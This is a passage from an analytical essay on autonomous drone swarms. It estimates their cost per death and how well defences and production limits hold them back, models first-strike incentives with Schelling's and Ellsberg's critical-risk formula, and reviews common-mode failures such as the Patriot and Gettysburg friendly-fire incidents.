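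| Ukrainian price, front-line ratio | $500 | 45 | $45,000 | 4.5 million | $4.5 billion |

The number of drones per death makes the most difference. Raising the price to $500 multiplies the cost by five. Using the front-line ratio of 45 drones per death instead of two multiplies it by more than twenty, and most of that increase comes from drones that arrive without killing anyone. If a quarter of the drones arrive, about eleven arrive for each death. At the front-line ratio, the 200,000 drones that Aguirre expected to kill 100,000 people would kill about 4,400, which is closer to the toll of 11 September than to Hiroshima's.

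The largest Russian drone attack on Ukraine gives a similar ratio. On 13 and 14 May 2026 Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles, killing 24 people in Kyiv, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). That is 65 drones for each death in the capital, even if missiles caused none of the deaths. The ratio is close to 45 partly by luck, since these drones were much larger, many had targets outside Kyiv, and Russia was not necessarily trying to kill as many people as it could.

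Both ratios probably understate what drones could do to an unprepared crowd. Soldiers at the front spread out, dig in and watch the sky, and people in Kyiv have years of practice at taking shelter. But most people in any city are indoors at a given moment, and many of the rest would go inside once an attack began. A surprise attack on civilians would plausibly take between 4 and 45 drones per death, so killing 100,000 people would cost between $400 million and $4.5 billion. That is 10 to 100 times Aguirre's figure. Many governments could still afford it, but very few terrorist groups could.

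### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

The best-known public argument about such attacks began in November 2017, when the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*. In the short film, terrorists get hold of tiny autonomous drones that governments developed, and use them for mass killings. The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. A month after its release, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, responded with *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that mass killing by drones would be terrible but called the film "very much science fiction".

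Scharre agreed that the basic technology existed, but Mind Matters (2018) quotes him objecting to four of the film's other assumptions: that governments mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence against them exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists are capable of large coordinated attacks. He considered these assumptions questionable at best and "completely fanciful" at worst.

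Scharre's main argument was that every military technology has a countermeasure. The US government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down, hack or trap small drones, and even chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film. He later told Breaking Defense that people have more reason to invest in countermeasures as a threat grows. An attack that succeeded once might therefore fail the next time.

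In *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2018), Russell and his co-authors replied that it is an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" that a few people could launch essentially unlimited numbers of weapons. They also contested Scharre's doubts about mass production, citing the Switchblade, an American drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan that was designed to attack people and was already in mass production.

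The two sides were partly answering different questions. Russell and his co-authors were right that autonomy removes one limit on the size of an attack, but the other limits may still be strong. The Switchblade proved that an army would buy small anti-personnel drones in quantity, but not that any government would stockpile them to massacre civilians. Scharre showed that defences were possible, but a city might not have them in place on the day of an attack.

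Events have supported Russell's view on production. Governments now order small lethal drones by the million, though for the battlefield, not as weapons of mass destruction. The evidence on defences is more mixed.

### How many drones get through?

Ukraine's air force publishes the number of drones it stops each night. The figures below come from UNN's *Russia attacked Ukraine with 227 drones* (2026), UNN's *Russia attacked Ukraine with 132 drones* (2026) and UA.News' *Air Defense Forces Shot Down 161 Russian Drones Overnight* (2026).

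| Attack reported on | Drones launched | Stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2026 | 227 | 196 | 86% |
| 15 November 2026 | 132 | 106 | 80% |
| 21 November 2026 | 148 | 117 | 79% |
| 22 November 2026 | 186 | 161 | 87% |
| All four | 693 | 580 | 84% |

About 16 per cent of the drones were not stopped. The share that did damage was probably lower, because some were decoys and others were still in the air when the air force issued its morning reports.

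Russia's defences seem to do about as well against Ukrainian drones. In *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026), Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute told AP that, as a rule of thumb, 10 per cent get through and hit their targets. He said that launching more drones means more get through. If Russia did shoot down 1,336 drones and Withington's rule held that night, Ukraine launched nearly 1,500 and about 150 reached their targets.

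Scharre was therefore right that defences against drones can work, and they work much better than anything that could protect a city from a nuclear missile. But they let enough drones through that both sides find it worthwhile to keep launching them.

These rates may not apply to a mass launch of small autonomous drones against a peacetime city, which might stop far fewer than 84 per cent. The Ukrainian totals combine drones that were shot down with drones that were "suppressed", a category that includes jamming, and jamming a control link would not stop a drone that flies without one. The long-range drones also fly for hours, which gives defenders time to track them and move guns into position. Attacks by small drones would usually give less warning. And Ukraine has been improving its defences through more than four years of war, while most cities elsewhere have almost none.

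A wall or a closed window may protect someone from a small drone, though not from a large one carrying a 50-kilogram warhead. Ukraine has also hung nets, similar to Scharre's chicken wire, over long stretches of road near the front and even over parts of some towns. But nets have to be up before the attack, and *Drone WMDs* argues that they and other defences can protect particular places but never a whole city. Kallenborn cites an inventory of 537 counter-drone systems on the market, but notes that their effectiveness against swarms was uncertain and that some of the most promising were still in development.

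### Building drones and launching them together

One argument against a drone catastrophe is that production is limited. Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could procure enough autonomous weapons within the next decade or so to kill a million people, their threshold for a global catastrophe. They cited a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Jane's that the world would buy about 80,000 military surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over ten years. Consumers bought about 5 million drones in 2020. Maas and colleagues accepted that such an attack might become possible if civilian factories all switched to making weapons, or if states facing a major war greatly expanded production.

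Something like that expansion has now happened. President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). At that rate, Ukraine makes 2,000 drones in less than two hours, which is as many attack drones as Jane's forecast for the entire world over a decade. Jane's was presumably counting larger military aircraft, not converted hobby drones, but the argument is about small drones.

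The official figures are not fully consistent. Firsov's 8 to 9 million FPV drones exclude bombers and interceptors, which he believes Ukraine makes in even larger numbers, so his total would be well above Zelensky's 10 million. The upward trend is clearer, as deliveries to the defence ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026).

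Limited production is therefore no longer a convincing reason to rule out a million deaths. At four drones per death, a million deaths would take 4 million drones, or about five months of Ukrainian output. At 45 per death, they would take 45 million drones, or four and a half years of output. Alexey Turchin, whom Maas and colleagues discuss, suggested that the price might have to fall below $1 per drone before fleets of this size became viable. That threshold seems too strict, since even at $500 each, 4 million drones would cost $2 billion, or $4 billion with Aguirre's allowance for delivery.

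But the most drones that either side is known to have launched in one attack is 1,567, in May 2026. Ukraine produces that many in about an hour and a half. An attack with 400,000 drones would be more than 250 times as large.

This gap has several causes. Drones that can fly hundreds of kilometres are much bigger and more expensive than FPVs, and make up a small part of the total. The cheap ones have a short range, so someone has to bring them close to their targets. Armies at war also use up most of the drones they receive instead of stockpiling them. Ukraine would have to hold back two weeks of its entire output to collect 400,000 drones, and more than five months of it to collect 4.5 million.

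The attacker also needs people and equipment to prepare and launch the drones. China's Atlas carries 48 drones on each launch vehicle, so 200,000 drones would fill more than 4,000 vehicles. A denser system is conceivable, but nobody has publicly shown one working at anything near this scale. Thousands of small drones can fly together in light shows, and Russell noted in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* that displays of more than 3,000 were becoming routine. But those drones are unarmed and fly a planned route over a site their operators have prepared.

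This weakens Aguirre's claim that such a weapon needs very little support. One person could give the order, and nobody would have to steer the drones or watch what they did. But thousands of people would probably have to store, move, arm and launch them, so the attacker would still need something much like an army. Some of those people might refuse or warn others, although they would not need to know the targets.

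### Who would want such a weapon?

The attackers in *Slaughterbots* are terrorists, who would find these obstacles hardest to overcome. Maas and colleagues think it unlikely that a non-state group could scale up an attack to a global catastrophe, or prepare one of that size undetected. The known drone attacks by such groups have been small. Islamic State carried out more than 100 in one month during the battle of Mosul, and in January 2018 a group sent 13 home-made drones against two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it stopped all 13 and that no one was injured.

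Russell wrote that small numbers of home-made autonomous drones would be little different from the piloted ones that such groups already have, and that deaths in an atrocity might rise from the tens to the hundreds. He fears instead that groups will be able to buy autonomous weapons in bulk. In the podcast, Kallenborn said that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, failed to make an effective biological weapon despite having resources he put at about a billion dollars. Russell answered that companies already sell autonomous drones, whereas none sell biological weapons.

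Their disagreement therefore depends on whether large numbers of such drones reach the open market. Scharre is confident that governments can keep weapons from terrorists, but this is more plausible for stealth aircraft than for a $500 drone. Legal exports have begun on a small scale. On 1 July 2026 Ukraine issued its first export licence for finished combat drones, which were for the US Army. Those drones need pilots, and supplying the US Army is very different from supplying a militia.

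States could afford a mass launch, but many that might want one already have better options. Maas and colleagues cite estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead. Aguirre's figure of $40 million for 100,000 deaths falls within that range. At $400 million, the drones would cost at least seven times as much as a warhead. But to get a warhead, a country without nuclear weapons would have to pay for a whole nuclear programme and obtain materials that other governments control, so drones might still appeal to it.

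Drone swarms would make a poor substitute for nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Kallenborn points out that a deterrent has to be reliable, and that the many possible defences make the effect of a drone attack hard to predict. A government that threatened to kill 100,000 people might kill only 4,000 and still face the retaliation that 100,000 deaths would have provoked. Maas and colleagues expect armed forces to add swarms to their existing deterrents rather than replace them.

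Most of these obstacles apply to an attack on a defended foreign city. They matter less if a government turns the weapons on people it already controls, because it would not need to get the drones across a border or past air defences, and it could kill over months instead of in one launch. Kallenborn warns that states might be drawn to autonomous swarms as weapons of genocide, and Maas and colleagues list mass repression and genocide among the cases that need more research. Governments have carried out genocides with rifles and machetes, so a shortage of weapons has rarely prevented them, but autonomy could reduce the number of people who have to agree to take part.

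## Would such weapons make it more tempting to strike first?

A drone force far too small to kill 100,000 people could still cause a war if it frightened a neighbour into attacking first. Altmann warned of this kind of danger from autonomous weapons in 2004. Two governments that both prefer peace may still each conclude that attacking is safer than waiting. This reasoning dates from the early nuclear age.

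### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear of an attack could reinforce itself until it caused one. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

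Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out how much fear it takes. Suppose a government has to choose between waiting and striking. Let P be the value it places on peace, F the value of a war in which it strikes first, S the value of a war in which the other side does, and q the chance that the other side will attack. Waiting brings peace with probability 1 − q and a surprise attack with probability q, so it is worth (1 − q)P + qS. Striking is worth F. It therefore pays to strike when

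q > (P − F) / (P − S)

The top of the fraction is the loss from attacking an opponent who would have stayed peaceful, and the bottom is the loss from waiting for an opponent who then attacks. Ellsberg called the fraction the "critical risk".

Suppose peace is worth 0, striking first (F) −20 and being struck first (S) −100. The threshold is 20/100, or 0.20, so the government would attack only if it saw more than a one-in-five chance that the other side would. Now suppose that drone swarms let whoever attacks first destroy more and suffer less, so that F rises to −10 and S falls to −120. The threshold drops to 10/120, or about 0.08. Peace is still the best outcome for everyone, but the government would now attack if it saw a one-in-ten chance of being attacked, which would not have been enough before.

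These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. In this example, changing F alone would lower the threshold to 0.10, while changing S alone would lower it only to 0.17. Most of the danger here comes from making a first strike less damaging to the attacker, rather than more damaging to the victim.

The value of peace can also fall. Ellsberg mentions a government that is losing a limited war or losing allies. If P drops to −10 while the other values stay as they were at the start, the threshold falls from 0.20 to 0.11. With the values for swarms, it falls to zero, so any suspicion would be enough. This is one reason weapons that seem harmless in quiet years could be dangerous in a crisis.

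Schelling's answer was more reassuring than the burglar story suggests. He assumed that each side has some fixed chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, that both sides know these chances, and that they otherwise calculate correctly. In his main example, both stay at peace if the chance is 20 per cent each, and both attack if it is 80 per cent. War is certain above 50 per cent, but below that, worrying about the other side's worries adds nothing to the risk.

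Fear multiplies if people react nervously instead of calculating, and Schelling found that warning systems can make it multiply even among calm people. An alarm sensitive enough to catch nearly every real attack will sometimes mistake a seagull for a bomber. A more fearful government will usually make its alarm more sensitive, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake and gives its rival a reason to make its own alarm more sensitive too. With autonomous weapons, the alarm's sensitivity might be a setting in the software that decides whether an approaching swarm is hostile. The rival could not see that setting and might well assume the worst.

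### How autonomous weapons could lower the threshold

Altmann and Sauer begin by arguing that if one leading military power deployed autonomous weapons, others would very likely follow. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs uranium and centrifuges, which other states can watch for. Autonomous weapons mostly need commercial parts, plus software that people can copy or steal. In 2017, the price of lidar, the laser sensor used in self-driving cars, had recently dropped from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Russia now builds attack drones around cheap commercial computers, which supports this part of their argument.

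Autonomous weapons can also react faster than remotely piloted ones because they don't wait for a person. If two swarms are close together in a crisis, each side's software may have a fraction of a second to determine whether the other is attacking, and it could mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. Cold War missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and officers used that time to recognise several false alarms. A government that knows it won't have that time has more reason to strike first.

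Altmann and Sauer then argue that a planned surprise attack would become more attractive because it would put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, the weapons could be cheap, and a swarm arriving from many directions would be hard to stop. Small drones carry at most a few hundred grams of explosive, but that is enough to kill a political leader or wreck an antenna. Altmann and Sauer concede that none of this is radically new and that armies do not necessarily use a weapon more because it is cheap, but they think these advantages together give a strong incentive to attack first.

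The final step is the pressure to attack before being attacked. Each government knows that its rival has the same weapons and the same incentives, and it may have to use its own swarm before the rival destroys it. Altmann and Sauer add that the mere possibility of a disarming strike would make a rival more nervous, even if the other government had little interest in trying one. In the model, the weapons lower the threshold and raise each side's estimate of q, which brings the two closer together.

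They do not claim that this always happens, and they say these mechanisms do not apply if only one side has autonomous weapons. Their argument is a chain of plausible steps, based largely on Cold War history and on prototypes such as the 103 Perdix micro-drones that the Pentagon flew together in 2016. The "use them or lose them" step seems weakest to me, because it requires swarms that are hard to stop in flight but easy to destroy before launch.

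Horowitz reached a similar conclusion in his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*. According to the University of Oxford's summary of his talk of the same name, he concentrated on the speed of autonomous weapons and the loss of human control. In remarks reported in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, he saw a potentially "large risk" to crisis stability from conventional uses of autonomy. Fighting at machine speed can lead a country to win or lose a war faster. A government that expects a long war can absorb the first strike and mobilise. If it thinks the first few hours will decide the war, absorbing that strike looks much worse, and S falls even if the attack kills no more people than before.

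Horowitz (2026) has since set out the other side as well, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which is mainly about nuclear forces. He objects that many of the alarming arguments assume armed forces will act against their own interests, even though commanders want weapons that work and leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. He thinks there is too little evidence to settle the question. There is also too little evidence about conventional swarms, because no two great powers have yet faced each other in a crisis with large autonomous forces on both sides.

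### Starting a war without risking soldiers

A government may start a war because it expects to gain from it, not only because it is afraid. Autonomous weapons could make such a war easier to start by keeping the government's own soldiers at home, which raises F in the model. If F rises above P, striking first is the better choice even when q is zero and the other side poses no threat.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that, even on the optimistic assumption that these weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers do, leaders who used them in an offensive war would suffer less political damage because fewer of their own people would die. Better weapons would make this problem worse, so engineers could not solve it by improving the software.

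They expect that a government could invade or intervene in a much weaker country with less protest at home. The weaker country, unable to inflict many casualties on the battlefield, might turn to terrorism or assassination. Between equals, they expect more small clashes, any of which might grow into a larger war. They also point out that fewer soldiers would mean fewer witnesses to tell the public what was happening.

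There is some evidence that leaders use unmanned aircraft more freely. According to Altmann and Sauer, a war game by the Center for a New American Security, described in its *Proliferated Drones*, confirmed that drones remove hurdles that would have made leaders more cautious. Other researchers have found that American presidents, officials and voters are more willing to send drones than piloted aircraft.

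This evidence concerns raids and patrols, which differ greatly from a major war. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones already let a country attack without risking its soldiers, so autonomy mainly makes larger attacks possible. Drones alone cannot occupy a country, and a strong opponent can hit back at the attacker's cities. Military deaths also do not restrain every government, as Russia's heavy losses in Ukraine show. The argument is therefore most convincing for democracies considering attacks on weaker countries, and much less convincing for a deliberate war between great powers.

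### Could swarms make crises safer?

Ellsberg's formula can also support the opposite conclusion. He wanted the United States to replace vulnerable nuclear weapons with submarines and mobile missiles, because an enemy that cannot destroy them gains little by striking first. He criticized, for example, a plan to put unprotected, slow-reacting missiles at fixed sites in Europe. These missiles would have been dangerous to the Soviet Union if the United States fired first, but easy to destroy if the Soviet Union fired first, which would have given the Soviets a reason to attack early.

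Drones could resemble either kind of weapon, depending on where an army keeps them. Ten thousand drones in two warehouses near a border would be both a threat and a tempting target. If the army spread the same drones among hundreds of ordinary lorries, an attacker could not count on destroying many of them. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has managed to destroy the other's drone force in more than four years of war. Factories can also replace lost drones quickly, although this would help little in a war that lasted three days.

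An attacker who found the lorries full of drones might still miss them, because they could move before the strike arrived. Horowitz makes the same point about mobile nuclear missile launchers. But this protection may not last, because autonomous weapons that search an area on arrival are meant to find targets that have moved.

Swarms could also defend. Interceptor drones might stop enough of a surprise attack to make waiting less dangerous, which would improve S. But the same interceptors could protect an attacker from retaliation, which would improve F. The superpowers faced this problem with missile defences during the Cold War, and Altmann and Sauer note that fears of accidental nuclear war contributed to the decision to limit those defences.

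The table applies the formula to these cases, again with invented numbers. Peace is worth 0 in every row.

| Effect of the swarms | F | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | −20 | −100 | 0.20 |
| They favour a surprise attack | −10 | −120 | 0.08 |
| They survive a first strike and hit back hard | −60 | −120 | 0.50 |
| They protect the side that waits | −20 | −50 | 0.40 |
| They protect the side that waits and also blunt retaliation | −10 | −50 | 0.20 |

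In the third row, being struck first is as bad as in the second row, but striking first no longer helps much. In the fifth row, a good defence leaves the temptation to attack unchanged.

Real forces would probably include both drones that can be hidden and ships, runways and large radars that cannot easily be. Aircraft on the ground are also exposed, and Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian bombers showed that cheap drones can destroy them. Two countries that each had well-hidden swarms and exposed aircraft might both be tempted to strike first at the other's aircraft. They would have less reason to do so if the other side could still retaliate with drones that survived and could do most of the damage. The temptation depends on how much of each side's strength is in things that a swarm can find and destroy, which will differ between pairs of rivals.

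### How countries respond to losing a drone

Another reason for optimism is that a government may care less about losing a machine than about losing a crew. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this with war games in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He ran the games at Harvard and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in autumn 2017 (*Game of Drones*, 2019). He randomly assigned 28 players, all with military experience, to seven teams.

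Each team played a group of American military planners and had 30 minutes to respond to the same crisis. Katunia, a fictional country, had used a missile to shoot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, a fictional American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a piloted MC-12 and that its crew of four had died.

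None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. They preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew.

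The discussions suggest why. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But several players worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, and one team threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again.

Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. This makes the result more convincing than the seven games alone would. Still, all the participants were American, and the United States can easily replace a Predator. The players were also military planners, not politicians, and they faced a written scenario instead of an opponent who could hit back.

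Real incidents fit the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a piloted Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

The best-known case is from 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Tensions were already high because President Trump had pulled out of the nuclear agreement with Iran. The United States replied with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the lack of a wider war to the aircraft being a drone. Trump gave some support to this view, saying that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

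Trump wrote the next day that he had stopped air strikes on three sites ten minutes before they were to begin, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. He considered that disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The case shows restraint, but also that losing one drone can bring a government within minutes of killing people. Trump had time to ask how many people would die, which he would not have had if automated forces had been replying to each other.

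Restraint after each loss may also encourage more incidents. In another war game run by Lin-Greenberg, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its piloted aircraft. His later book, summarised in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, says that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that states gain ways to confront each other without going to war. Whether this makes war less likely depends on how many more incidents there are and how much less likely each one is to lead to war. If drones halved the chance that an incident would lead to war but tripled the number of incidents, the total risk would rise by about half.

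None of these cases involved more than one lost drone at a time. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if repeated losses seriously reduce a country's ability to fight, and a country with a small fleet would reach that point sooner. Destroying a thousand drones on the ground could weaken a country that much in one morning. That country might then see the attack as the start of a war, even if nobody had died.

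An attack by thousands of drones would differ even more. In the war games and over the Gulf, the drone was the target, and its owner could stay calm because no one was on board. If drones were the attackers, the government deciding how to respond would have people dead on the ground, and it would have little reason to care that the drones had no one on board.

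## How could a malfunction become a large attack?

A drone attack could also kill a country's civilians without anyone on the other side having ordered it, because complicated machines and the people who run them sometimes fail. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argued that an army should consider both how often a weapon fails and how much harm it could do before a person notices and stops it. He called this harm the weapon's "damage potential". It depends on the warhead, the kind of target, how fast the weapon attacks, how many munitions it carries, how far it can travel and how long a person needs to step in.

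He compared weapons that hunt radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or suspected radar, while the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. If the same software flaw made both mistake a civilian radar for an enemy one, the HARM would hit a civilian radar only if one happened to be near its path during its short flight, but the Harpy would have hours to find one. Each weapon can hit only one radar, and the operator can stop launching more, though Harpies already in the air may be impossible to recall.

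A reusable drone with the same flaw and several missiles would be worse. Scharre imagined one that stays up for 8 to 24 hours and attacks without approval. It could go on hitting the wrong radars until it ran out of missiles. Requiring human approval for each shot would do more to limit the number of errors than to prevent the first one, because the operator might still approve the first mistake but could refuse the next request after seeing the result.

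Armed forces also have to decide in advance what a drone should do if it loses contact with its operator. They can restrict it to targets that a person has already approved, let it also shoot back in self-defence, or let it go on choosing new targets. Scharre calls these settings "fail-safe", "fail-dangerous" and "fail-deadly". With a fail-deadly setting, a fault could continue with nobody able to correct it.

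### One flaw in many copies

One flaw can easily make many identical machines running identical software fail in the same way at the same time, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same moment, because they differ in training, temperament and what they have seen. Scharre gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when the planes crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Tests had not revealed how crossing the line would affect the software, although everyone knew the line existed.

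Suppose an army launches 96 drones, reportedly the most that one operator of China's Atlas system can control, and each has a 5 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target. If the errors are independent, about five drones (96 × 0.05) will attack the wrong target on average. Suppose instead that the drones share a flaw, which some condition triggers in 5 per cent of launches, making all 96 attack the wrong targets. The average is still about five per launch, but the flaw causes no errors in 95 per cent of launches and 96 in each of the rest.

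| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of drones that err | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Chance that no drone errs | 0.7% | 95% |
| Chance that 24 or more err | Less than 1 in 10 billion | 5% |
| Chance that all 96 err | Effectively zero | 5% |

The shared flaw is also harder to find. Independent errors appear in almost every launch, so the army soon learns that its drones are unreliable and can plan for that. With the shared flaw, 19 launches in 20 go perfectly. An army that tested the whole force ten times would have about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing the flaw.

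Real forces would usually fall between these extremes. Drones over different streets encounter different things, so a flaw in recognising vehicles might affect only the ten that pass a bus depot. All 96 would fail only if the trigger reached every drone, as a date, a faulty update or a wrong map would. An enemy that found the flaw could also choose when to trigger it, and the 5 per cent figure would then no longer apply. Scharre expects opponents to look for ways to fool or hack such weapons.

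Engineers who find a flaw in one drone can correct it in all the copies, but the correction helps only with later launches.

Even a rare failure becomes likely if an army uses its weapons often enough. If each activation has a probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n activations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each activation has a 0.1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent over 1,000 activations and more than 99 per cent over 5,000, which is roughly the number of Shahed-type drones Russia launches in a month. A failure may produce one stray drone if each activation releases a single drone, but it may produce 96 if each activation releases 96 drones with a shared flaw.

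All these percentages are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Organisations can also be very bad at estimating them. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 flights later.

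### Patriot, Vincennes and Knight Capital

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two aircraft from its own side, killing three people. In March, a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which lets friendly aircraft identify themselves by radio, should have corrected the error but failed. The operator had to approve the shot and did, and both of the Tornado's crew died. A day later, another Patriot locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on it and destroyed its radar.

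The army then kept its Patriots on standby so that they would not fire automatically. On 2 April, one of them falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of interference from other radars. The operator switched the system to "ready" as a precaution, either not knowing or having forgotten that it was in automatic mode and would fire as soon as it was ready. The missile it fired hit a US Navy fighter and killed the pilot. According to Scharre, army investigators could not establish why the missile had headed for that aircraft.

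The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed badly in many earlier exercises and that nobody had properly fixed it. The Patriot was set up to work largely automatically, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas the Patriots defended, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. The board estimated that the 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill someone. It also judged the Patriot a substantial success at missile defense, its main purpose, because none of the nine missiles did any damage.

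Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft, because the conditions that led to the Tornado shootdown would probably have recurred. This seems right, but the people in charge were not a perfect safeguard. They noticed the first mistake and changed the procedure, but a Patriot shot down another aircraft little more than a week later.

In July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner during a skirmish with Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles, had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Only the Vincennes made this mistake. The captain of the Sides, an American frigate nearby, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. If copies of one faulty program had made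 the judgment on both ships, both would probably have got it wrong.

A clear example of a machine running out of control comes from finance. On 1 August 2012, trading software at the American firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The stock-market regulator, the SEC (2013), traced this to two mistakes. In 2005 the firm moved a section of code, which left an old function unable to recognise when an order had been filled. The firm no longer meant to use this function but had not removed it. In July 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly, and some customer orders set off the old function, which kept sending orders to the market after the customer orders had been filled.

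Knight lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The firm's computers had sent staff 97 emails pointing to an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The orders continued while engineers looked for the fault, because the firm had no control that automatically stopped trading when its losses or purchases grew too large. The SEC also noted that Knight did not compare the number of orders leaving the software with the number entering it.

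The comparison fits software that commands a whole force better than it fits a single attack drone, which can explode only once and so cannot repeat its mistake 4 million times. If that software failed to register that a target was destroyed, it could keep sending drones until the launchers were empty. Comparing the number of launches with the number a commander had approved would catch this fault, but not one that sent 96 approved drones to the wrong place.

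### Recent mistakes in the Red Sea and the Gulf

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, fired missiles at two US Navy jets returning to their aircraft carrier. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the carrier group with drones and missiles, and the cruiser's crew thought the jets were anti-ship missiles. One missile hit a jet after the two men aboard had ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

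Navy investigators blamed both equipment and people in a report published in December 2025, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's IFF system and data link were faulty, and the sailors on duty did not know that IFF had stopped working. They had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given everything he could have known.

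The IFF problem also affected ships other than the Gettysburg, including some that were not cruisers. A naval officer told reporters that the Navy had found it "across the board", and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, so this was a flaw shared across a fleet at war. One reason it did not cause a series of shootdowns may be that the crews still had to decide whether to fire.

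The crew was slow to respond, however. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the officer responsible gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Atlas could release all 96 of its drones in that time.

The war between the United States and Iran has produced several more misidentifications. On the morning of 2 March 2026, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggested ground-based missiles. But The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, a single Kuwaiti pilot had fired three missiles. An Iranian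 drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait shortly before, and Kuwaiti forces were tense. Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that they had caused the confusion by flying into Kuwait to attack an American base (Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*).

On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary finding quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. The pilot survived.

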